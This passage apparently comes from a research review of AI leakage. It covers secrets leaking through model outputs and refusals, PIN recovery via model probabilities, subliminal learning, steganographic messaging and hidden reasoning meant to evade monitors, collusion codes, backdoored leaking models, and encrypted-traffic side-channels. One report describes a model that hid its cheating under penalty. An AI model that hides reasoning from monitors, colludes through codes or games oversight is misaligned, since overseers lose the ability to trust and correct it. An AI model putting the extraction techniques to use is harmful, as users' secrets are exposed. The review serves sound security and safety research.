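A decoder that reads lists of numbers might work only by detecting that the secret appears too often or too rarely. To test whether other features also leak the secret, Fairoze and colleagues took 178 real user prompts from a public collection of chats and hid a single digit in the context. They deleted every digit from the replies, then trained separate decoders on length, on 22 measures of writing style, and on sentence embeddings, which represent numerically what a text is about.

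| Model | Length | Style | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 33% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 36% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 33% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 38% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26% | 20% | 20% |

Guessing gives 10%, and with 80 test cases, scores of 13% or less can't be distinguished from guessing. Length leaked the digit in all six models, which is worrying because someone on the network can often estimate length even when the traffic is encrypted. Even GPT-5.4 nano, which resisted the other attacks, leaked some information through all three features. It may have resisted those attacks only because a few weak clues can identify one digit out of ten but not one number out of 10,000.

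In a test closer to how people use assistants, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of memories from one user's profile and asked it to write ordinary messages. They then trained a classifier to predict from a message whether a particular memory had been in the context. For comparison, they had a second model look for the memory in the text of each message.

| | Present memories detected | False alarms | Advantage |
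|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Judge that reads the text | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

The advantage is the difference between the first two columns. At the judge's low false-alarm rate, the classifier detected 14.0% of the memories. If a given memory is present half the time, about 85% of the classifier's alarms at this setting are right, compared with 77% of the judge's. At its default setting, the classifier raises many more alarms, but only two-thirds of them are right.

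In one example, Opus wrote an email to a performance review committee that mentioned four days of leave for a court case. Both methods detected that memory, but only the classifier detected that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email doesn't mention.

The test covered 15 memories from a single profile, and the classifier was trained on those same memories. The colleague could use this method to check for a diagnosis he had in mind, but not to discover something he hadn't thought of. The result also counts memories that were relevant to a message, such as the leave, so it doesn't isolate the influence of irrelevant ones.

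In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues showed that planted instructions can often make agents deliberately transmit a long secret that they refuse to state when asked directly.

### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues think the numeric leaks come mainly from suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value it has to protect. Suppose the secret is 47 and the model picks random numbers from 00 to 99, except that it never writes 47. One list of 20 numbers reveals little, because about 81 of the 99 other numbers will also be missing. After 25 lists, on average fewer than one other number is still missing. After 50 lists, 47 is almost certainly the only missing number, so an observer can infer that it is the secret.

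They measure suppression as

1 − P(secret) / P_uniform

where P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the numbers the model writes and P_uniform is how often it would appear by chance. The model in the example has a suppression of 1. If it wrote 47 in 0.3% of cases instead of the expected 1%, its suppression would be 0.7. Real models also have favourite numbers that they write too often, so a decoder has to learn each model's habits before it can recognise a suspicious gap.

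If suppression causes the leak, only the protected number should leak. Fairoze and colleagues found this when they put other two-digit numbers in the context beside the secret. The decoders recovered the secret in 54% of cases from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49% from GPT-5.4 and 38% from Opus, but recovered the other numbers only about as often as guessing would.

When the secret was instead one line in a memory file full of other details, as it might be in a real assistant, recovery stayed at 60% for Gemini but fell to 3% for Opus and 1% for GPT-5.4. A larger experiment in this setting recovered 0.3% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 1.2% from Gemini. These rates are 30 and 115 times chance, but an attacker would still fail nearly every time.

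Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that hardly do. Among the three leaky models that Fairoze and colleagues compared separately, the correlation was 0.50, which is meaningless with so few models. Opus suppressed the secret less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 against 0.69) yet leaked more. Suppression seems to be a better explanation of whether a model leaks than of how much it leaks.

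If telling a model to protect a value makes the model avoid it, a more forceful instruction could make it leak more. Fairoze and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction that accompanied a two-digit secret. The table shows the share of digits their decoders got right, compared with 10% for random guessing.

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short line | Entry in a memory file |
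|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |

Opus and GPT-5.4 leaked the most when given the most emphatic instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed the secret almost completely under every wording and leaked about the same amount each time.

The low figures in this table are weak evidence that the replies carry no trace of the secret, because Fairoze and colleagues trained each decoder only on replies to the standard instruction. A decoder trained on replies to the short instruction might find traces that these decoders missed. The test also used only ten different secrets. The high figures are stronger evidence, since they show that the long policy did not prevent the leak even when the attacker had trained the decoder on a different instruction.

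Fairoze and colleagues also suggest that more capable models leak more. In OLMo 3, an open model whose earlier training stages are public, an attacker's remaining uncertainty about the secret fell from 2.91 bits before instruction training to 1.37 bits at the end. This is reasonable evidence for one model, but their comparison across the eight commercial models is weaker because removing either Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite makes the relationship statistically insignificant.

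### What refusals reveal

A model can also leak information by refusing to answer. Before their main experiments, Fairoze and colleagues asked the eight models directly for the secret code, 160 times in total, and the models always refused. Some replies denied that there was a code, but others acknowledged confidential instructions, which confirms that there is something to look for. Developers who want to hide a rule's existence may therefore need the model to lie about it.

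A model's refusals reveal more when they depend on the subject of the question. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji et al., 2026) studies models after unlearning, an attempt to make them forget particular facts. Several unlearning methods train the model to refuse questions about those facts. The paper gives the example of a clinical assistant that has to forget a patient's HIV treatment. If the assistant answers most questions about patients but refuses one that links this patient to HIV, the refusal reveals the link.

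One attack finds what a model has been made to forget by asking similar questions about many people and concentrating on those that draw unusual refusals. In tests on three small open models, it identified the forgotten person, or pair of entities, every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. The attacker saw only text but had a set of questions that the model still answered, and these also mentioned the forgotten people.

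An attacker can also map refusals without a particular person in mind. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) searched for every topic that the open model Tulu 3 would refuse to discuss. The program found 31 of 36 known topics within 1,000 prompts, but it had to supply the opening words of the model's replies, which not every service allows.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports an experiment in which 52 of 895 replies leaked a protected value. Of those, 27 were refusals that quoted the value while declining to give it. These refusals are explicit flows, and a simple search for the value would catch them. Leaks can be subtler when software has a model score a list of possible answers. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether a model that chooses "withhold" still identifies the protected fact through its scores for the other options.

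A refusal reveals nothing about a secret if the model would have refused in the same way whatever the secret was. The woman's assistant could decline every question about her health, including the one about asthma. Her colleague would learn that she has a privacy rule, as many healthy people do. But the assistant could then no longer give harmless answers, even when she would like it to.

### PINs recovered with the model's own probabilities

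Bhardwaj and colleagues used a different attack, which involves no trained decoder. They gave Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for ten random even numbers. Their attacker has a copy of the model and knows the wording of the instructions. For any candidate PIN s, the attacker can therefore put s into the instructions and calculate how probable the observed list would have been. The score for a list of T tokens is

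(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | c(s), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where c(s) is the context with s in it. The attacker adds up the scores over all the lists and picks the PIN with the highest total.

In the simplest test, the attacker saw one list and had to identify which of four PINs, if any, was in the context. The attacker was right in 77.2% of 250 trials, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy stayed above 73% after Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit.

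They then searched all 10,000 possible PINs, using about 20 of these filtered lists for each secret. The attack identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly and placed 36 among its top five guesses, so a thief with five attempts at a cash machine would succeed nearly three times in four. A filter that checks for the PIN or anything close to it would not have helped, because none of these lists contained such a number.

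Qwen3-8B seems to output the exact PIN more often than chance, while the large commercial models avoid the PIN. About 2% of Qwen3-8B's lists contained the exact PIN. Ten different even numbers picked uniformly at random would include a given even PIN only 0.2% of the time, and would never include an odd one. Both biases make the output depend on the secret, so an attacker can exploit either.

The attack depends heavily on which model produces the lists and which model scores them. It worked less well when Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo 2 each scored their own lists, recovering one of six PINs with Phi-3.5-Mini and none with OLMo 2. When those models scored Qwen3-8B's lists, they did much worse than Qwen3-8B itself. The attack therefore threatens companies that run open models, whose weights anyone can download. It does not directly threaten services that keep their weights private, but the results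 from trained decoders show that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent leaks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the scores from which Qwen3-8B calculates its token probabilities, but only for the 22 tokens it uses to write numbers. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
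|---|---|---|---|
| PINs recovered | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Perplexity, noise on number tokens only | 8.30 | 8.80 | 10.27 |
| Perplexity, noise on all tokens | 8.30 | 19.3 | 252 |

Adding noise to every token ruined the model, while adding it to the number tokens did modest harm. It is unclear whether noise on the number tokens protects the PIN, because the experiment used only six PINs and the runs without noise used more precise model weights, so the difference in precision could account for some of the drop. The method also assumes that the secret leaks through a short list of known tokens, which would not be true of a diagnosis that affects the wording of an email.

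### Guarding a secret and ignoring it

Stricter instructions reduced the leak in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, which seems to contradict what Fairoze and colleagues found. With the default instruction not to reveal the PIN, the one-list test identified the right condition 79.2% of the time. Telling Qwen3-8B not to let the PIN affect its numbers reduced this to 60.0%, and telling it to act as if there were no PIN reduced it to 50.4%. Warning it that someone would audit the output for leaks reduced the rate to 44.0%, still more than twice chance.

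However, the instructions asked for different things, which may explain the different results. The long policy that increased leakage from Opus told the model to guard the number against every kind of disclosure, which gives it a reason to avoid that number. Two of the three instructions that helped with Qwen3-8B told it to ignore the number. A model that could ignore a secret completely would satisfy noninterference, but deliberately avoiding the secret makes the output depend on it. The audit warning fits this explanation less well, because it draws attention to the secret but helped the most.

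The model may matter as much as the wording of the instructions. If Qwen3-8B's outputs are biased towards the PIN, an instruction that shifts them away from it could bring them closer to normal. The same instruction could move outputs further from normal in a model whose outputs are already biased away from the secret. This is a guess, because nobody has yet tried both sets of instructions on the same model.

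Short instructions also had different effects in the two studies. One line reduced the attack on Opus to chance, but an equally short one left Qwen3-8B's PIN easy to identify. The attacker in the Qwen3-8B study had the model's weights and didn't depend on a decoder trained for another instruction. The Opus result therefore doesn't show that a casual instruction is safe. Developers would probably do better to tell a model to disregard a secret than to stress its importance, and better still to keep the secret out of the context when the task doesn't need it.

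### What the attacks require

Both attacks rely on favourable conditions. The attacker knows that the secret is a number and how many digits it has. The secret numbers are short and random, and the most successful prompts ask for more numbers. Fairoze and colleagues add that the instructions must single out a particular value to protect. If the instructions only make a general request to be discreet, the model has no specific value to avoid, and their decoders recover nothing.

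Knowing which model is in use also helps the attacker, but it is not strictly necessary. A decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro left 4.9 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit secret held by Opus, compared with 4.2 bits for one trained on Opus and 6.64 bits for an attacker with no information.

Neither study tried to recover a long random password or free text, such as a sentence in a medical file. The memory experiment comes closest to recovering free text, but the attacker needed a list of possible answers.

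An attacker would not need indirect leakage to get secrets from many models. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) hid a 16-character code in the instructions of 363 models available through one online service. An AI agent guided by a human persuaded 296 of them to print the code. Indirect leakage matters most when a model can resist such persuasion, or when an observer can see a model's output but can't question it freely.

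### Subliminal learning

Traces of a context in a model's output can also affect another model trained on that output. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Alex Cloud and others gave a "teacher" model an instruction saying that it loved owls, then had it produce sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to owls and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour passed some of it on in the same way.

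Cloud and others called this subliminal learning. Gisler and colleagues tested whether it also works through ordinary sentences. They had a version of GPT-4.1 nano that had a preference for dolphins paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to dolphins, and used other models to check that the meaning stayed the same. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 points even when the sentences contained insults about dolphins. The effect was 11 points for eagles, two or three for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

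The leak in these experiments was partly prompted, since the teacher's instructions also told it to imbue its answers with its love for the animal. Even so, the checks found almost no change in meaning that could explain the transfer.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a consistent direction, called a steering vector. This shift changes what the teacher says about cats and, slightly, which numbers it picks. A student trained to imitate the numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the preference for cats. When they removed the shift from the teacher before it produced the numbers, the student acquired almost no preference for cats. Removing the corresponding shift from a trained student eliminated more than half of the preference, so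 other mechanisms may contribute.

This account also explains why the effect rarely crosses between models, since a direction that represents "cats" in one model represents something else in another. Transfer between models seems to need more meaningful text. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to transfer positive feelings about subjects such as New York City and Stalin between model families. Gisler and colleagues point out that this text still contained associations with the subject after filtering.

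The effect depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. They found that the preference transferred best with medium-sized add-ons and not at all when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the student seeing the same opening instructions in training and in use. One student named wolves 50% of the time with matching instructions and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training.

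The title of that paper now looks too strong. With a learning rate adjusted to the size of the add-on and enough training examples, up to a million in some runs, the same kind of student learns the preference at every add-on size and also when the whole model is trained. The amount of data needed still limits the risk. Most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples to transfer one preference, which *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes to noise obscuring a weak signal. The experiments also transferred general tendencies, and it is much harder to imagine a student learning one user's PIN from lists of unrelated numbers.

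Filtering the training data helps only sometimes. Much of the signal is in the roughly one-tenth of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Excluding these tokens from the student's training removes much of the effect. But a developer can find them only by building teachers with other preferences for comparison, which is difficult when nobody knows what trait to look for.

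Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, instead tried methods that estimate how much each piece of data contributed to a behaviour. The best method worked well for a preference for dogs but much less well for a preference for elephants in the same model, and the researchers could not explain the difference. These methods also start from a known behaviour, so a developer has to suspect the trait first. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the training data and testing that model directly, so that developers don't have to find the signal in the text.

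## Experiments on language models that hide messages deliberately

Most of the leaks in the previous experiments came from models that were neither told to signal anything nor rewarded for it. Other researchers have asked or trained models to hide messages and measured how well they do it.

Hidden communication can require four abilities. The sender has to encode a message in ordinary-looking text, and the receiver has to decode it. If they haven't been given a code, they have to settle on the same one without contact. A model that hides its own reasoning has to work through a problem in text that seems to be about something else. Current models can often encode and decode short messages. Few can agree on a concealed code, and hidden reasoning has mostly failed unless researchers chose a convenient task or trained the model for a long time.

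### Encoding and decoding

The usual test gives one copy of a model a phrase to hide and checks whether a second copy can read it. Artur Zolkowski and others used such a test in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025) and found that the leading models of the time could pass hidden messages. But when the second copy can't read the phrase, the score doesn't show which copy caused the failure.

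Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, tested hiding a message and recovering it separately. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash an ordinary request, a phrase of up to four words to hide in the reply, and an encoding rule. A second copy of the same model tried to recover the phrase from the request, the reply and the rule. A separate program, which knew the phrase, searched the reply for it using a fixed list of patterns.

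The second copies recovered the phrase from 4,821 of 7,200 replies. In 168 of the 2,379 failures, the program found the phrase, so the decoder had missed it. Encoding failures are probably much more common. Under one rule, for example, 337 of GPT-5.4 mini's 400 replies were too short to hold the phrase in the prescribed way. The exact split between encoding and decoding failures is uncertain because the program misses some encodings, including those in 946 replies from which the decoder recovered the phrase.

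A model's apparent skill at encoding also depends on which patterns the researchers think to check. Gemini ranked last under the original list of patterns, with a verified phrase in 42.8% of its replies. Tailor and colleagues then noticed that Gemini often applied the rules in ways they hadn't specified. When they added six patterns to the list and rechecked the same replies, Gemini ranked first, at 71.0%.

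The models differed even more as decoders. In one set of 158 replies, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 1. The main difficulty was extracting the hidden symbols from the text. In a test on 72 replies, GPT-5.4 mini reconstructed the message 29 times from symbols it had extracted itself, and all 72 times when the researchers supplied the correct symbols. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 25 and 56.

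Some successful decoding may be partly guesswork. When the researchers changed one letter of the hidden phrase, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in 4. Many of the changes produced misspellings, which Gemini may have corrected. When the researchers replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was clearly reading something in the text. But filling gaps with plausible English wouldn't help a decoder recover a random password, so these rates may overstate how well passwords could be recovered.

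A further evaluation covered six models and eight encoding rules:

| Model | Messages recovered | Recovered from text that stated the message openly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4% | 4.2% |

The Llama models succeeded only a few times, and in most of those cases anyone could have read the message. The stronger models sometimes hid their messages well. In 8 of the 48 combinations of model and rule, a monitor tended to rate replies with a hidden message as less suspicious than ordinary ones, although the two sets of replies were not to the same requests.

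These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks for a hidden message and supplies the rule, but not how often a deployed model hides messages without being asked.

### Agreeing on a code without prior contact

Two copies of a model have the same training, so they may make the same choices without communicating. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) reports an early test in which two copies of GPT-4 named the same simple coding scheme 40% of the time, though naming a scheme is easier than using it.

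Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested both steps together with a guessing game. One copy of a model, the sender, sees two words, learns which one is the target, and writes a description of each. A separate copy, the receiver, reads the descriptions and picks the target. Both copies know the rules, but nobody suggests a code to them. Each pair comes up twice, with a different target each time, and counts as a success only if the receiver is right both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

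In another version, the sender had to hide the signal from a small model acting as an outside reader. Any description the model flagged counted as a failure.

| Model | Free to signal openly | Told to conceal the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 23% |
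| Qwen3.6-35B | 69% | 5% |

The middle column shows little about secret codes because senders often just wrote which word was the target. When the signal had to be hidden, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was reliable. Some of the low scores may underestimate the models' ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, often reached its 2,500-token limit while reconsidering how to hide the signal, and an unfinished answer counted as a failure.

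Sharing the same training seems to help models exchange hidden messages. Shirnin and Kudelya took 30 pairs of words on which each of three models had succeeded with a copy of itself, then tested the models with each other. Success fell from 100% to between 40% and 83%, depending on which model wrote and which read.

The game is much easier than secret coordination between deployed agents. The receiver knows that a signal exists and has only two answers to choose from, so each round conveys at most one bit. In a few informal attempts, the researchers saw no successful coordination when the receiver wasn't told to expect a signal. The outside reader was also easy to fool because it looked only for obvious signals. Even Gemini's 92% therefore doesn't show that its signals would escape a reader searching for them.

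### Reasoning in hidden form

Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Hidden reasoning would defeat this, because the text could look like work on one problem while the model used it to solve another.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes hidden reasoning from two simpler skills. In hidden messaging, the model conceals values it already has. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in a code that looks strange to any reader. Hidden reasoning combines the two, and the model must read its own concealed notes to take each new step.

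A fair test of hidden reasoning compares the model's accuracy when it writes hidden notes with its accuracy when it answers immediately. Models can solve many small problems without writing anything down, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that the hidden notes helped.

Zolkowski and others reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a changing direction correctly about 75.5% of the time when told to hide its reasoning with either of two codes, compared with 72.1% without a code. Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with seven models of similar ability, because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Two of the seven also improved. But the instructions for hiding the reasoning had explained the task more fully than the comparison instructions. Adding the same explanation to the comparison instructions raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models.

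This accounted for the whole gain with one code and about half with the other. In a larger test, the two models that had improved kept advantages of 3.7 and 5.3 points. But their replies didn't contain the hidden notes, since decoding the replies gave the right values no more often than chance. Replies that decoded better were also no more likely to end in a correct answer. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to write in code makes a model work through the problem step by step, but they haven't tested this. Their result can't establish what GPT-4.5 did, though the flaw in the comparison affects the original result too.

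They then tested newer models in July 2026 with a shell game, in which a ball sits under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. Each model had to track the ball inside a reply to an unrelated request. None of the eight models did better this way than when it answered immediately. GPT-5.5 improved when it could use an undisguised code, so it could reason in code but could not also make the code look like an ordinary reply. The models typically got the first few positions right and then dropped to chance. They had probably worked out those early positions without notes and then written them down.

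The tests excluded Claude models because they often refused to try. Their refusals reflect their training but don't show whether they can hide messages.

The result was different when the visible task was to try several ways of packing items into a bag. Each attempt involves arbitrary choices, which a model can use to hide notes. On this task, GPT-5.5 tracked a two-valued state over 24 steps with 92% accuracy, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. Guessing would give 50%. The other eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, lost track of the state. Schulz and colleagues suggest that arbitrary choices help because the model doesn't have to work on the visible and hidden tasks at the same time. They note that agents' records contain many such choices, so the packing task may be less unusual than it looks.

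### How much training hidden reasoning takes

Training may bring out an ability that a prompt does not. Schulz and colleagues therefore trained six open models on worked examples of hidden messaging and hidden reasoning. In one task, the model had to keep a running total. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to encode 95% of the values correctly.

| Model | Hidden messaging | Hidden reasoning |
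|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 |

All six models learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. They could learn to hide values and to reason in code fairly quickly, so the difficulty seems to be doing both at once.

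The failures in the table don't set an upper limit on what these models can do. gpt-oss-120B failed to learn the running total in 10,000 steps but learned the shell game in 1,900. Qwen would have seemed unable to learn the task if training had stopped at step 9,000. It didn't get a single complete sequence right until step 4,300 and was still below 10% at about step 9,500, but it passed 90% within roughly another 900 steps.

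Training by reward gave similar results. After 760 steps, Qwen3.6-35B still encoded only 69% of the values correctly in a hidden-reasoning task where guessing gives 50%. With the packing task, it reached 100% in about 20 steps, but the researchers rewarded each correct hidden value in that run, which ordinary training would not do. When they rewarded only a correct final answer and an unsuspicious reply, Qwen3.6-35B learned nothing in 40 steps. Qwen3.5-397B, which is about eleven times larger, reached 100% by step 30 and used hidden notes although nobody rewarded them directly. Its prompt described the code, so it didn't invent one, and its replies looked fairly suspicious to the monitor.

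To check whether trained models used their notes, Schulz and colleagues changed one hidden value and let the model continue. The two runs that learned the packing task by reward carried the error into 84% and 71% of the later values, which is good evidence that they used the notes. Some of the other trained models recovered the true values after early errors or lost track altogether, so accurate hidden notes are weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than they seem.

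These tests should make hidden reasoning easier than it would be in practice, since the researchers asked for it, supplied codes and chose simple problems. But they trained only open models and tested leading commercial ones only with prompts, so a company that trained its best model to hide its reasoning might have more success.

### Penalties on visible reasoning

Developers might accidentally train a model to hide its reasoning, though few would do so on purpose. If they penalise a model for writing about a forbidden plan, it could learn either to drop the plan or just to stop mentioning it.

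Earlier evidence supports the second outcome. In 2024 Yohan Mathew and others showed that hidden messaging can emerge when training rewards a model for getting information past a monitor. In 2025 Bowen Baker and others penalised a model for writing openly about cheating on its tasks. The model stopped writing about it but continued to cheat. The experiment didn't establish whether the remaining text contained the reasoning in another form or the model had stopped writing it down.

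In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for tracking a series of coin flips and penalised it for writing "heads" or "tails" in its reasoning. In one successful run, the model began using other letters for the two sides and answered 98% of the questions correctly. When the researchers started its reasoning with a fixed letter that was often wrong, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance. A similar opening without the letter did not lower accuracy, which shows that the model was using its new code to find the answer.

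In another task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story believed, with a penalty for writing certain names. It learned to replace them with nicknames, initials and other substitutes, and did the same with names that had never appeared in training. A developer who penalises a few harmless words could therefore teach a model to avoid other words too. The evidence that the model used the substitutes in its reasoning is weaker than in the coin task, where Skaf and colleagues inserted false codes. In the story task, they infer it from the scores, which fell as the names disappeared and then recovered.

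The model didn't find a code easily. Only one of three final runs of the coin task succeeded in six hours, even after the researchers had adjusted the training to encourage exploration. The model learned faster when they suggested a code. In early runs of the story task, an unrelated answer-format instruction gave the model a way to avoid the penalty. Small details of a prompt may affect whether a model finds a code and which one it finds.

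Skaf and colleagues call the result steganographic because their monitor, which only searched for banned words, couldn't detect it. A person reading the coin task would easily see that the letters stood for the two sides. The result is encoded reasoning under Schulz and colleagues' stricter definition, and models learn encoded reasoning much more readily than hidden reasoning. The experiment shows that penalties can make reasoning harder to monitor, but it doesn't show that they lead models to disguise reasoning as something else.

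Nobody had observed hidden reasoning in a commercial model when Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026. They give three possible reasons: current training may put little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may lack enough control over what they write in it, or the skill may be hard to learn. Their experiments support the last reason, but a new training method could change the other two.

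### Models trained to leak secrets

An attacker could also train a model to leak and then get someone else to use it. The woman with epilepsy might install an assistant built on such a model, and its emails about trains could contain a hidden password from its context.

In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained versions of Llama and Ministral to hide a four-letter secret in a 32-token reply. A receiver with the key could recover the whole secret from between 9% and 78% of replies, depending on the model and the training. A random guess would be right about once in 457,000 tries. In an earlier attack of this type, an analyst without the key could learn to read every secret from the replies, but the new version makes that harder.

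Training a model only to leak also lowered its average score on four standard tests by 9 to 33 percentage points. A company would probably notice the drop and not use the model. Mixing in ordinary training examples reduced the drop to 3 to 7 points for models trained with LoRA, which still leaked about as well as before.

How often a model leaks can depend heavily on the kind of request. One version of Ministral hid the complete secret in 75% of its replies to requests like those in its training, but in only 2% of its replies to two other kinds. Others leaked about equally often on all three kinds. A company that tests a suspect model with the wrong requests could find almost no leaks.

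Comparing the model's writing with that of the original model is not a reliable test either, because harmless training also changes how a model writes. Westphal and colleagues prove lower limits on the change that a hidden message requires and argue that these limits are small. In their example, a message of ten bits per token needs a relative entropy of only 0.038 bits per token. But the example assumes that the token required by the message is already the model's second choice, which would rarely be true at ten bits per token, so the change would usually be much larger. Their measurements are better evidence, because at one bit per token most of the leaking models stayed within the range of change that heavy training normally produces.

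The researchers had more success with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. At the last layer, probes predicted 95% to 100% of the hidden bits in most of the leaking models, compared with about 60% in the originals. Using these probes requires knowing how the model encodes the secret. A second kind requires only a set of prompts with known secrets, and it also recovered more from most of the leaking models than from the originals.

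After mixed training, the first kind of probe still got at least 96% of the bits right in 15 of 16 cases. When Westphal and colleagues scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the replies, this probe distinguished the trained models from the originals in only three of eight cases. The second kind still worked, except on fully retrained versions of Ministral.

Bhardwaj and colleagues could read most of a PIN from the activations of a model that nobody had trained to leak, so a readable secret isn't evidence of tampering by itself. To detect tampering, a defender has to compare the suspect model with the original, which requires access to the internals of both. A company running an open model usually has that access, but customers of a service that returns only text can't see inside either model.

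Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may also find ways to train models that probes can't detect. Probes examine only the model, so they would have found nothing unusual in Pandey and colleagues' experiment, where the model was unaltered and the software around it selected the messages.

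## Observations of encrypted traffic from deployed AI services

In most of the experiments so far, the observer could read what the model wrote. An internet provider, or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, sees only encrypted packets, but can record the size and timing of each one. Since 2024, researchers have used such recordings to infer what people ask chatbots and what their agents are doing. The methods work well in the laboratory, but how well they would work on a busy network is much less certain.

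### What encryption leaves visible

Most AI services protect their connections with TLS, the standard encryption for websites. TLS scrambles the content of a message but hardly changes its length. With the ciphers that most services use,

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

TLS hides the content of messages but not their size. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes this as an inherent property of TLS rather than a flaw in it. Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user can start reading. If every token travels in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the length of every token. A service that sent each reply in one piece would reveal only its total length.

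The internet company Cloudflare recorded a model's reply to a question about Portugal. In Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, the packet containing "Port" is 95 bytes long and the next, containing "ug", is 93. Subtracting the letters leaves 91 bytes of packaging in both cases. If the reply continued "al is a southern country" with the same packaging, the observer would see these sizes:

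| Token | Port | ug | al | is | a | southern | country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet size in bytes | 95 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 93 | 100 | 99 |
| Size minus 91 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

The last four tokens each include the space before the word.

Many sentences can have the same token lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so nearly 800,000 sentences fit. Context rules out most of them, and language models are good at using context. The researchers trained a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into text, using each reconstructed sentence to help with the next. They also trained it on sample replies from the assistant they were attacking, from which it learned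 the assistant's stock phrases.

In one example, an assistant asked a user for more details about a rash. The reconstruction matched the reply except that it had "some" instead of "more" and "feel" instead of "look", and all four words are the same length. Weiss and colleagues accurately reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. An eavesdropper has no way to check which reconstructions are right.

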